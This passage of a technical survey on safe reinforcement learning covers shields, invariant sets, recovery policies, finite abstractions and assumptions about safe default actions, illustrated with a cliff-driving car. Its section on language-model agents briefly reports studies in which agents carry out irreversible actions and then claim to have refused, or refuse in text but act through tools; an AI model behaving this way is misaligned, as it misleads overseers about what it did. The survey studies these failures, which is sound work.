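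If the designer instead assumes that the noise never exceeds 4 in magnitude, the agent can aim anywhere within 1 of zero and stay inside the interval forever. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart from data, because Gaussian noise exceeds 4 only about once in 16,000 steps. So whether a safe action exists can depend on how the designer models events that nobody has observed.

### Shields that compare risks

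In all these states, a strict shield allows no actions. A safety filter that looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one also finds none. What the agent does then depends on how this case was programmed. In one comparison, Georgescu and colleagues let a shield for the mine pump allow every action whenever its two rules conflicted. The resulting controller met the requirements in every training run but in none of the test runs, where high water and methane could occur together.

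Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid the empty list by comparing actions with each other. For each action they compute $\text{val}(s,a)$, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes $a$ in $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot \text{val}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{val}(s,a').$$

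This $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is, and is unrelated to the probabilities written as $\delta$ in learning theorems. The shield allows only the least risky actions at $\delta = 1$, any action up to 20 times as risky as the least risky one at $\delta = 0.05$, and every action at $\delta = 0$. It always allows the least risky action, so it never blocks every action.

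At $(5,1)$, with failing brakes, braking has a risk of one in a million, keeping the speed one in 100,000, and accelerating about one in 50. With $\delta = 0.05$ the shield blocks only accelerating. If the agent keeps its speed, it reaches $(4,1)$, where the lowest available risk is one in 100,000. Keeping the speed again is ten times as risky, so the shield allows it again. The same happens at every cell down to $(0,1)$, where braking has a risk of 0.1 and keeping the speed has a risk of 1, which is still within the factor of 20. A car that starts with a risk of one in a million can therefore drive over the edge in six steps, all of which the shield allows.

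Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety requirement with high probability. The risk assigned to each action assumes optimal choices afterwards, which the shield doesn't enforce. They do prove that the shield never removes the safest action, so from every state the lowest achievable risk is the same with the shield as without it.

An absolute limit on risk would restore a bound but can again leave the agent with no allowed actions. A shield that blocks every action with a risk above 0.05 blocks all actions at $(0,1)$, and a car that braked at every step from $(5,1)$ can still arrive there after five failures. Jansen and colleagues also consider rating each action by the worst choices that could follow it. That would give a guarantee that holds whatever the agent does later, but in the cliff example the worst later choice is always to drive off,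 so every action in every state has a risk of 1.

A relative shield behaves oddly when the lowest possible risk is zero or one. For a parked car the lowest risk is zero, and 20 times that is still zero, so the shield permits only parking, as a strict shield would. At $(2,3)$ every action leads to certain failure, so all actions have the same risk and the shield blocks none of them.

Jansen and colleagues computed risks only ten steps ahead, because over an unlimited horizon the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the model accumulate. In the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the unsafe event is being caught by a ghost, a learning agent in a small maze with one ghost won 84 percent of its training games with a shield and 4 percent without. The shield raised the win rate from 4 to 40 percent with two ghosts in a larger maze, and from 1 to 7 percent with three.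 With four ghosts the agent never won, although the shield raised its average score from $-129$ to 340. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding it.

### Making the violation smaller

When every action leads to a violation, the violations may still differ in size. At $(2,3)$, with reliable brakes, a driver who brakes twice goes over the edge at speed 1, and one who keeps going does so at speed 3. Several methods use this difference. They assign each state a number $h(s)$, which is positive in unsafe states, where it measures severity, and zero or negative in safe ones. Zhang and colleagues call the largest value along a trajectory its peak harm. The worst violation under a policy, and the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve, are then

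$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \sup_{k \ge 0} h(s_k), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

These definitions assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. When failures are random, the designer also has to choose whether to limit the average violation or the worst possible one.

A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. In feasible states the agent maximizes reward subject to $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$. In infeasible states it ignores reward and minimizes $V_h^\pi(s)$. If $h$ is the speed at which the car goes over, and zero on the road, then $V_h^*$ is 1 at $(2,3)$ and $(0,2)$, 2 at $(1,3)$ and $(0,3)$, and zero in the other 20 states. Under this method the driver brakes in all four infeasible states, including $(2,3)$, where a relative shield does not favor any action.

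Zhang and colleagues build both objectives into one safety filter. They train a neural network to estimate $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst violation that follows action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent then acts as safely as possible. A second network changes the proposed action $a_{\text{nom}}$ into the executed action $a$ so as to keep this sum small:

$$\|a - a_{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \lambda \, [Q_h(s,a) + m]_+.$$

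Here $m$ is a safety margin, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If the proposed action is acceptable, the sum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. If no action is acceptable, the second term is positive everywhere, and the large weight drives the filter toward the action with the smallest predicted violation. An exact minimizer's predicted violation is within $D^2/\lambda$ of the smallest one, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions, because switching actions can reduce the first term by at most $D^2$.

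The first test of the filter used a point that moves along a line, where the exact answer is known. The point has position $p$ and velocity $v$, the agent can accelerate it by at most 1 in either direction, and it must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The reward draws it toward positions outside that interval. Under full braking the point travels another $v^2/2$ before it stops, so a start at $p = 0.8$ and $v = 0.8$ is infeasible because the point overshoots by at least 0.12. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were infeasible. The filter never allowed a violation from a feasible start. Its mean overshoot from the infeasible starts was 0.1499, the same as the optimal controller's. These results depend on a large weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at a quarter of that value, almost no run was safe and the mean overshoot rose to 0.33.

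On the simulated 29-joint humanoid, the exact answer is unknown. When the robot had only to walk near protected areas, the filter kept 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs safe and retained 97 percent of the reward of an unfiltered controller. The unfiltered controller was safe in 80 percent of runs. When the simulator also pushed the robot at the start of each run, the share of safe runs fell to 85.5 percent with the filter, compared with 21.5 percent without one and 84.5 percent for the best version of an older type of filter. In the runs where every method failed, the mean peak penetration into the area was 0.153 with the filter, 0.165 to 0.175 with the older filters, and 0.253 without one. The advantage over the older filters is small compared with the standard deviation across runs, which was 0.184.

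In the pushing task, the reward fell from about 115 to 80 because the robot learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. Falling does not count as unsafe, so the filter is working as intended, but the result depends on the designer ranking the two harms correctly. The measure also does not include how hard the robot hits anything. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee. The bound of $D^2/\lambda$ applies only to the predicted violation, and the prediction may be wrong.

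How much a method can reduce harm also depends on how finely $h$ measures it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets $h$ to $-1$ in every safe state and 25 in every unsafe one. The exact $V_h^*$ is then 25 in every infeasible state, so it can't distinguish a mild violation from a severe one. The learned version discounts the future, so it favours actions that postpone the violation. To act, the method generates candidate actions and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those it predicts to be safe. If it predicts that none are safe, it picks the one with the smallest predicted violation.

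Of the eight methods compared on 26 benchmark tasks, only this one and FISOR stayed within the cost limit every time. The limit is an average of 5 or 10 cost units per episode, depending on the task, so a method can stay within it and still commit violations. FISOR failed on all 17 tasks in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, after they had removed the violations from its training data.

### Recovery policies and repaired rules

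A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the ordinary one is about to lose its last safe action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents built on large language models, which read a description of the situation and answer with an action. Their filter uses a monitor to estimate whether the proposed action still leaves a way to avoid failure, and a fallback policy to replace the action if it doesn't. They train both by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of actions, such as a collision or a depleted bank account. They report that in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the filter detected danger more reliably than existing guardrails and didn't reduce task performance.

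The fallback policy has to take over inside the invariant set, because outside it no fallback policy is guaranteed to prevent failure. In the cliff car example, a recovery policy can stop the car if it takes over at $(5,2)$, but can only slow its fall if it takes over at $(2,3)$. Pandya and colleagues approximate the boundary with a learned estimate, so their filter may also hand over too late.

When conflicting rules leave no safe action, one remedy is to change the rules. Georgescu and colleagues add a component that detects violations of the shield's assumptions. In the mine pump example, it pauses the agent when high water and methane occur together, then searches for weaker assumptions that fit the observation. If the rules are impossible to satisfy under those assumptions, it weakens the rules too before computing a new shield. The repaired rule requires pumping only if there is no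 methane. They prove that the new rules can be satisfied whenever the new assumptions hold, and that the agent has an allowed action in the state where it was paused.

In the tests where methane and high water could occur together, the repaired shield met the repaired rules in every run, and its reward was only slightly below that of a shield that ignored the conflict. Under those rules, however, a controller that lets the mine flood counts as fully compliant in a run with high water and constant methane. To ensure that the water eventually goes down, Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that there will always be another methane-free period of at least two steps. The repair also determines which danger takes priority. Preferring a flood to an explosion is reasonable in a mine, but the proof would hold equally well if the program had weakened the other rule instead.

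In the second test, the game *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as assumed in the shield's design. Shields built on that assumption failed in at least 99 percent of runs. The repaired shield still enforced the rule that oxygen must never run out but dropped the requirement to reach some of the divers. With it, the submarine never ran out of oxygen.

### The assumption of a harmless default

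Pausing the agent during a repair is safe only if nothing bad happens meanwhile, and much of the field assumes more generally that a safe option exists. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines a shield that replaces an unsafe choice with "a safe default action", which requires that such an action exist. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) assume that the learner knows a strictly safe policy, arguing that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

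The assumption that a safe action exists holds in many applications, including two of the three examples Stradi and colleagues use to introduce their subject. A program that bids for advertising space spends nothing if it doesn't bid, and a recommendation system can't show offensive content if it shows nothing. In these cases the harm comes only from the agent's own actions. The assumption is also easy to check there, and it spares the designer from computing an invariant set.

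The remaining example is a self-driving car, which can crash because the agent does nothing. Whether a default is harmless depends on the state. For the cliff car, if doing nothing means keeping the current speed, the default is safe only in the six states where the car is already parked. An emergency stop is safe in 20 states if the brakes always work, but only in those six if they fail one time in ten. A default action is really a policy, and someone has to determine the controlled invariant set of states from which it is safe.

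Some systems have no resting state. An aircraft in flight can't stop where it is, and switching off its engines makes its situation worse. The pilot's fallback is a landing, a long sequence of actions that needs fuel, altitude and a runway within reach. Closing the water tank's valve eventually runs the tank dry, and leaving the valve open can make the tank overflow. Switching off the mine pump prevents an explosion but not a flood. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues include tasks with and without a safe resting state. In the walking task every start is feasible because the robot can stand still, but in the pushing task the robot is already losing its balance, so standing still is no longer an option.

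### Refusal as a language model's default

For language models, refusing a request is the usual counterpart of an emergency stop. Constrained training, which maximizes a model's helpfulness while keeping its harmlessness score above a threshold, makes a related assumption. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows a starting model that exceeds every harmlessness threshold by some margin, and suggests using an ordinary fine-tuned reference model. The training objective contains the logarithm of the current margin, which is undefined if the margin is zero or negative, so the method cannot start from a model that violates a threshold.

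*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) assumes that a strictly safe policy exists. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) assumes that one exists among the policies the model can represent, all of which give every possible response at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. This excludes a model that always refuses, because any possible response that is harmful keeps a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. A small positive harm budget may therefore be feasible, but a budget of zero is not.

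A model that mostly refuses would presumably satisfy these constraints if the raters count refusals as harmless. Chen and colleagues also average their constraint over prompts, so it can hold even if refusing is the wrong response to some of them. For example, a parent who writes that a child has swallowed bleach needs an answer, and a refusal could delay help.

Work on agents that act through software tools assumes more explicitly that a safe action exists. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests an instruction that the agent must quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions. The instruction doesn't require the agent to check whether quitting itself has negative consequences. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) makes refusal a separate action that ends the task, on the grounds that this keeps one unsafe step from leading to others.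 In the tests of *AURA-Eval* (2026), every refusal counted as safe. Some of these tests offer no safe way to carry out the request, but an agent that can refuse still has a safe action, unlike the cliff car at $(2,3)$.

Refusal protects only if it stops the action before harm occurs. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. It tests agents on pairs of tasks, and an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models write with what they do. Models that refused a request in conversation often carried it out when they had a tool for it, in some cases for 66 percent of refused requests. A guarantee that relies on refusal therefore has to cover the tool call rather than the text.

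*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training suits harmful content because the harm is in the model's output. The harm of an action, however, depends on whether the user authorized it, which the model cannot tell from the text. The paper proposes giving an agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing them outside the model. For the constraints in this section, this amounts to a shield, so it has the same problem in states where every permitted action is bad.

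Blocking alone can also stall an agent. *MENTOR* (2026) finds that agents whose shield blocks a tool call without suggesting another often repeat the blocked call, or try other blocked ones, until they run out of attempts. Stopping can itself break a rule. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must run checks before installing software and archive the scan report before ending the task, so quitting straight after the checks breaks the second rule. *MENTOR* responds to a blocked call by suggesting one that the rules allow, either a missing prerequisite or a corrected version of the call. This solves the stalling, but only in states where such a call exists.

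## Finite state and action sets, and finite models of infinite systems

The cliff car has 24 states on the road and three actions. A real car's distance and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and many of the theorems above do not cover it. Even new theory often assumes finiteness. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes finitely many states, actions and disturbances, so that the agent's value estimates form a list of fixed length and the convergence proof can work in finitely many dimensions. Proofs use finiteness in several separate steps, and any one of those steps can fail for an infinite system.

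### Stopping, and having a best action

On a finite MDP the backward algorithm must stop, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. With infinitely many states it may run forever. Suppose an agent stands a pole on its end and cannot touch it again. The pole's lean doubles at every step, and the pole falls once the lean exceeds 1 degree. The first round deletes every lean above 1/2 degree, the second every lean above 1/4 degree, and so on. After ten rounds a lean of 1/1024 degree is still in the set, although a pole with that lean falls at the eleventh step. Only a pole with exactly zero lean never falls, and no finite number of rounds deletes all the other leans.

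If the action set is infinite too, even the limit can include a state with no safe action. Suppose the agent chooses the lean when it sets the pole down, and can choose any lean except exactly zero. The state in which it still holds the pole survives every round, because some lean is always small enough to keep the pole up for that many steps. But every lean it can choose ends in a fall. This can't happen with a finite list of leans. If the state survived every round, one lean on the list would have to work for infinitely many rounds, and since the sets only shrink, it would then work for all of them.

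Shields that compare risks, like that of Jansen and colleagues, have the same weakness, because they need a least risky action to exist. Suppose that the pole now stays where the agent puts it, and that a draught knocks it over with a probability equal to its lean in degrees. The agent can make the risk as small as it likes but not zero, so no action is the least risky. The lower limit of the risks is zero, and every action is riskier than that, so the shield blocks them all. Finiteness helps in the same way with reward. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) cites a textbook theorem that, in MDPs with finitely many actions and bounded rewards, the agent can act optimally by taking one fixed action in each state.

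### Counting visits and adding up errors

In learning theorems for finite MDPs, the agent usually estimates each transition probability by trying an action in a state many times and counting where it ends up. On a continuous road, a car will almost certainly never return to exactly the same distance and speed, so it gets at most one trial of an action in any state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard confidence interval for such counts. At 95 percent confidence, a single trial shows only that the observed next state has a probability between 2.5 and 100 percent. Theorems for continuous spaces therefore need another source of information, usually the assumption that nearby states behave alike.

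The safety proof needs all the intervals to be correct at once. If there are $\psi$ possible transitions and each interval is wrong with probability at most $\tau$, then all of them are correct with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count up to $|S|^2|A|$ transitions when the designer doesn't know which ones are possible. The cliff car has 25 states, including the unsafe one, and three actions, which gives 1,875 intervals. To keep the total error at 5 percent, each interval may fail with a probability of only about 0.000027. With a continuum of states, the allowed failure probability would be exactly zero for almost every interval. Those intervals would have to run from 0 to 1, so they would give no information about the transition probabilities.

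### A linear programme of finite size

A designer who knows a finite constrained MDP can find its best policy by linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. When later rewards and costs count less by a discount factor $\gamma$, the unknowns are $q(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le d,$$

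$$\sum_a q(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

In the last line, visits to a state equal the probability $\mu(s')$ of starting there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. The policy then takes each action with probability proportional to its $q$. For the cliff car, this problem has 75 unknowns, and an ordinary solver solves it immediately.

If a finite linear programme is feasible, there is also a finite multiplier $\lambda$ for which the maximum of reward minus $\lambda$ times (cost minus budget) equals the best reward achievable within the budget. Many learning algorithms use this guarantee, but with infinitely many actions such a multiplier may not exist. Take a single decision with an action $a$ between 0 and 1, a reward of $\sqrt{a}$, a cost of $a$ and a budget of zero. Only $a = 0$ meets the budget, but for any $\lambda$ of at least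 one half, $\sqrt{a} - \lambda a$ is largest at $a = 1/(4\lambda^2)$, which is above zero. If the actions are restricted to multiples of 0.1, $\lambda = 3.2$ is large enough to make $a = 0$ optimal. With multiples of 0.0001, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. Restricting the actions to a finite grid therefore restores the guarantee, but the multiplier it requires grows as the grid gets finer.

### Finite is not the same as small

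A robot with six state variables, each cut into 100 cells, has $10^{12}$ states. The proofs still hold for it, but their bounds are useless. Liu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proves that a learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes with small violations}, \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2} \text{ with none},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward and $\zeta$ is the safety margin. With three actions, 100 steps and a loss of 10 points out of 100, the first formula gives $3 \times 10^{16}$ episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. At one episode per second that is about a billion years. With a margin of 10, the second formula gives a hundred times as many.

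A better algorithm would not help in the worst case. Liu's first rate matches the known lower bound for reinforcement learning without constraints. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that even when every reward is zero and the learner only has to find a safe policy, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to $|S||A|$. These bounds describe environments in which a trial in one state gives the agent no information about the others, which is rarely true of real robots.

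Large problems are hard because the agent has so many state-action pairs to try, $3 \times 10^{12}$ of them in a problem with $10^{12}$ states, and not because the errors add up. Moving from 25 states to $10^{12}$ cuts each interval's share of the error to about $2 \times 10^{-26}$, but the number of trials depends only on the logarithm of that share. The agent therefore needs only about five times as many trials per pair to put the same upper limit on the probability of a transition it has never seen.

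Computing a shield has the same problem even without any learning. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present a tool that took 218 seconds to build a shield for a bouncing ball, simulating nine starting points in each of 1.43 million cells. With six dimensions, three points per variable make 729 per cell, and at the same speed $10^{12}$ cells would take about four centuries.

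Designers avoid this by leaving variables out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only the state features that matter to the safety rule. For a pole on a moving cart, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, used the pole's angle and angular velocity and ignored the cart's position and speed, which don't affect whether the pole falls. This took 900 cells instead of the 810,000 needed for all four variables at the same resolution. Leaving out a variable that does matter can make the shield unsound. The rule of thumb in the 2025 paper is to omit a variable only if it has the same value every time the agent acts or if it only records performance.

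### What an abstraction must allow

An abstraction puts the real states into finitely many groups. Write $\alpha(s)$ for the group of state $s$. Safety carries over from the abstraction to the real system under two conditions:

1. Whenever the real system can move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the abstraction has a transition from $\alpha(s)$ to $\alpha(s')$ under $a$.
2. A group counts as safe only if every state in it is safe.

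The abstraction needs no probabilities, and it may contain transitions that never happen in reality.

To prove this, let $W$ be the set of groups that the backward algorithm returns when run on the groups. In state $s$, the shield allows an action if all its transitions from $\alpha(s)$ lead to groups in $W$. If the system is in a state whose group belongs to $W$, the shield allows at least one action. After any allowed action, the system is in some state $s'$. By the first condition, $\alpha(s')$ is one of the groups that the shield checked, so it belongs to $W$. By the second condition, $s'$ is safe, and the same argument applies from $s'$.

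Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a version for limits on the probability of a violation. Their shield, built from a finite abstraction that groups states together, keeps that probability within the limit even when the system is infinite. To prove that the shield also loses little reward, they assume that each sequence of groups and actions can come from only one sequence of real states. Without this assumption, the best safe policy might behave differently in two states in the same group, and it might be impossible to certify that policy.

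### What coarse groups cost

The converse is false, because a real system can have a safe policy that the abstraction misses. In the cliff car example, suppose the designer groups distances 2 and 3 at speed 3. Braking from this group leaves the car at speed 2 with either zero cells or one cell left. The car cannot recover with zero cells left, so the algorithm deletes the whole group, including the recoverable state $(3,3)$.

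That loses only one state out of 20. If the designer groups the distances in pairs at every speed (0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5), the abstraction has 12 groups instead of 24 states and loses only one more recoverable state, $(1,2)$. But the car can now never reach the last cell. At distance 1 the shield has to allow for the car already being on the last cell, so it forbids all movement. A car that moves straight to the last cell from distance 2 or 3 arrives too fast to stop. The shield is perfectly safe, but behind it the car cannot make the parcel delivery that took four steps behind a perfect filter.

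A coarse grid can also leave no safe cells. Suppose the pole's lean, from 0 to 1 degree, is divided into 100 equal cells. A lean in the first cell can double into the second, a lean in the second doubles into the third or fourth, and so on until the pole falls. If each round deletes the cells that can lead to a fall or to a deleted cell, all 100 are gone after seven rounds, although a pole with zero lean never falls. This happens because the first cell contains both zero and small leans that grow. Narrower cells would only add a few rounds, but a separate cell for exactly zero would solve the problem.

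### Grids that follow the motion

Brorholt and colleagues describe the same effect for a point that circles around a disc-shaped obstacle. A point outside the disc never hits it, but on a square grid with cells one unit wide, the algorithm deletes every cell, because each contains some point whose next position lies in a cell already deleted. In polar coordinates, which give the point's angle and its distance from the centre, the distance never changes. The cells' edges then run parallel to both the obstacle and the motion, so the algorithm deletes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

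A 2024 paper proved that a shield computed in transformed coordinates is also safe in the original ones. In one example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing while hitting it as rarely as possible. With height and velocity as coordinates, the shield needed 520,000 cells and 19 minutes of computing. A ball's mechanical energy stays the same while it rises or falls, so replacing height with energy reduced this to 650 cells and 1.3 seconds. With energy and height as coordinates, however, the algorithm deletes every cell, because these two values don't determine whether the ball is going up or down.

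For a satellite avoiding obstacles, the reduction was smaller, from 176,400 cells to 27,300. The cart-pole system has no such constant quantity, so they looked for coordinates by experiment. They ran the algorithm for only three rounds on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the boundary that appeared, and measured angular velocity relative to that curve. This cut the grid from 900 cells to 400.

The 2025 tool automates the construction and can also use transformed coordinates. It merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which reduced the ball's 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions without changing the shield. But the tool breaks the first condition of the proof. Computing every possible transition exactly is impossible for the general systems it accepts, so it simulates sample points from each cell and records where they go. It can therefore miss transitions, which could make the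 shield allow unsafe actions. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge this and check the finished shield by simulation. None of 10,000 two-minute runs with the ball failed, which puts the failure rate below 0.053 percent per run at 99 percent confidence. This is good evidence for the ball, but it is a statistical result for one trained policy, not a proof for every policy the shield allows.

### When reality leaves the abstraction

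If the real system makes a transition that the abstraction lacks, the proof no longer applies. In the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, such a transition moves the game into the paradise state, which counts as a win for the agent. This rule is hard to avoid because the environment picks the readings in the game. If an impossible reading counted as a loss for the agent, the environment could pick one at any time and win from every state. But the game never leaves the paradise state, so one faulty sensor reading can switch the shield off for the rest of the run, even if the tank is working normally.

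A shield that looks up the allowed actions from the current state alone is less affected by errors in its abstraction. Suppose the abstraction assumes that the cliff car's brakes always work, and they fail once at $(5,1)$. The car arrives at $(4,1)$, which is in the shield's table, so the shield keeps blocking acceleration wherever the table disallows it. The guarantee no longer holds, since the brakes may fail again, but most of the protection remains.

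A finite grid also has an edge, and the tool of Brorholt and colleagues sends everything beyond it to one extra cell that the system never leaves. By default the tool then reports an error. The user can instead declare the outside safe or unsafe, or have the tool classify it by testing sample states there. If the outside is unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, because the ball might leave the grid. If it is declared safe, the shield permits more actions, but the proof covers only behavior inside the grid.

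*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) makes the condition explicit by defining which environments are compatible with a shield, and its guarantee does not cover the others. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a shield may also block useful actions when its abstraction no longer fits. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) requires repaired assumptions to allow the observed behaviour and everything the old ones allowed, and the repair should keep as much of the original purpose as possible. Without that last requirement, a program could drop every assumption and every rule.

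### A menu of certified controllers

Another way to get a finite problem is to leave the states continuous and make only the actions finite. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadcopter with 14 state variables. The agent picks from a fixed list of settings, called gains, for a conventional controller that runs the motors. The gains determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position and attitude. If every setting on the list keeps the drone inside the same safe set, any choice is safe, even a random one during learning.

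The theorem of Tsai and colleagues does not prove their conclusion that the drone stays safe under any sequence of choices. It constructs a separate function for each setting to measure the tracking error, and shows that the error shrinks until it is within some limit. Each function has its own safe region, so a drone inside one region may be outside another when the agent switches settings.

Switching between two stable controllers can be dangerous. Let the error have two components, $(x, y)$. At each step, controller A turns it into $(2y, 0)$ and controller B turns it into $(0, 2x)$. Either controller alone removes the error within two steps. An agent that alternates between them, starting with B from $(1, 0)$, gets $(0, 2)$, then $(4, 0)$, then $(0, 8)$, and the error grows without limit. The certificate therefore has to cover one region that all the controllers share. Tsai and colleagues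 state this requirement in their problem setup, but their theorem does not establish it.

The problem did not appear in their simulations. They flew 40 ten-second flights with each of four ways of choosing the settings, and none became unsafe. The random chooser switched settings 987 times per flight on average, compared with 27 for the trained agent, but its largest pitch angle was only slightly higher. The setup also includes a minimum time between switches, which is a common remedy for this kind of instability but is not part of the theorem. The settings may well be compatible for this drone, although 40 flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 percent.

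### Closed sets instead of finite ones

Some theories do not require finiteness. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) apply the backward algorithm directly to continuous states. They prove that its sets shrink to exactly the maximal controlled invariant set if the set of safe states is closed (contains its boundary), the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and the action.

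Closedness replaces the earlier assumption of finitely many actions. In a state that survives every round, the actions that keep the agent inside the current set form a closed, bounded, nonempty set that shrinks from round to round. These shrinking sets always have at least one action in common, and that action is safe. This step fails in the pole example because the agent can choose leans arbitrarily close to zero but not zero itself.

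The proof must also choose one safe action for every state so that the resulting policy is measurable, meaning that the probabilities of its behaviour are well defined. Any choice works with finitely many states, but an arbitrary choice may not work with a continuum of states, so Wang and Zhang use a theorem that provides a suitable one.

Under these conditions the iteration converges to the correct set, but it may not get there in finitely many rounds. After $k$ rounds the set contains every state from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ steps, including some from which it must fail later. Stopping early can therefore leave unsafe states in the set, whereas a sound grid can only remove safe ones. In the pole example, the grid removes even the one lean that is safe forever, while after any finite number of rounds the exact set still contains some leans that are not.

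Wang and Zhang's learning method trains a classifier for each round on recorded data, and ends when the share of held-out states that pass has nearly stopped falling. They prove that, in environments without randomness and with limits on the classifiers' errors, the learned set after $k$ rounds contains only states from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ steps. On 17 simulated driving and robot tasks, the method met the limit on average cost every time and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. Its stated objective of zero violations is stricter than the limit used in those tests.

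## What must be known about the environment beforehand

The backward algorithm requires knowledge of which transitions are possible, whether it works on a grid or directly on continuous states. Designers seldom have complete knowledge of these transitions, so theorems assume different amounts of it. The strongest assumption is that the designer knows every transition that matters for safety. A weaker one is that the designer has a set of models that includes the true one. Some methods assume only that safety changes gradually from one state to the next, but they need other knowledge to compensate. Nearly all theorems also assume, often implicitly, that the environment stays the same and that the agent can see which state it is in.

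### Exact knowledge of the transitions

To prove that the probability of failure is zero, the designer needs exact knowledge of only the MDP's graph, meaning which transitions are possible. To prove that it is at most some limit, such as 2 percent, the designer also needs the exact transition probabilities.

Suppose engineers test the cliff car's brakes 100 times, see 10 failures, and take 10 percent as the true failure rate. Starting from $(1,1)$, a driver who always brakes goes over the edge after two failures in a row, so the engineers estimate the risk at 1 percent and accept a limit of 2 percent. If the true failure rate is 15 percent, the risk is 2.25 percent, and no driver can meet the limit from that state.

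### A set of models that contains the true one

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with an interval and compute the shield for the worst case within the intervals. After 10 failures in 100 trials, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. The worst-case risk from $(1,1)$ is about 3 percent, so no shield can guarantee a risk of at most 2 percent from there. After 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from about 8 to 12 percent and the worst-case risk is about 1.4 percent, so a shield exists. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy that this shield allows meets the limit in the real environment.

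The shield enforces the limit by passing a risk budget from each state to the next. The car starts at $(1,1)$ with a budget of 2 percent, and the shield allows an action only if the budgets of the possible next states average no more than the current budget in the worst case. No state may receive a budget below its own lowest worst-case risk. Keeping the speed leads to $(0,1)$, which needs a budget of 12 percent, so the shield blocks that action. Braking leads there at most 12 percent of the time, which uses 1.4 of the 2 percentage points in the budget. A car behind this shield can't drift over the edge in a series of allowed steps, as it could behind the shield that only compared the risks of actions.

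Intervals cannot prove that a transition is impossible, however many trials they are based on. One remedy is to assume that every transition that can occur has probability at least $p_{\min}$. Suppose an action has led to the same next state in every trial, and the designer wants a total error of 5 percent over the cliff car's 1,875 candidate transitions. If $p_{\min}$ is 5 percent, 219 trials rule out any other next state. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, as for the nearly perfect brakes, ruling them out takes about 11 million trials.

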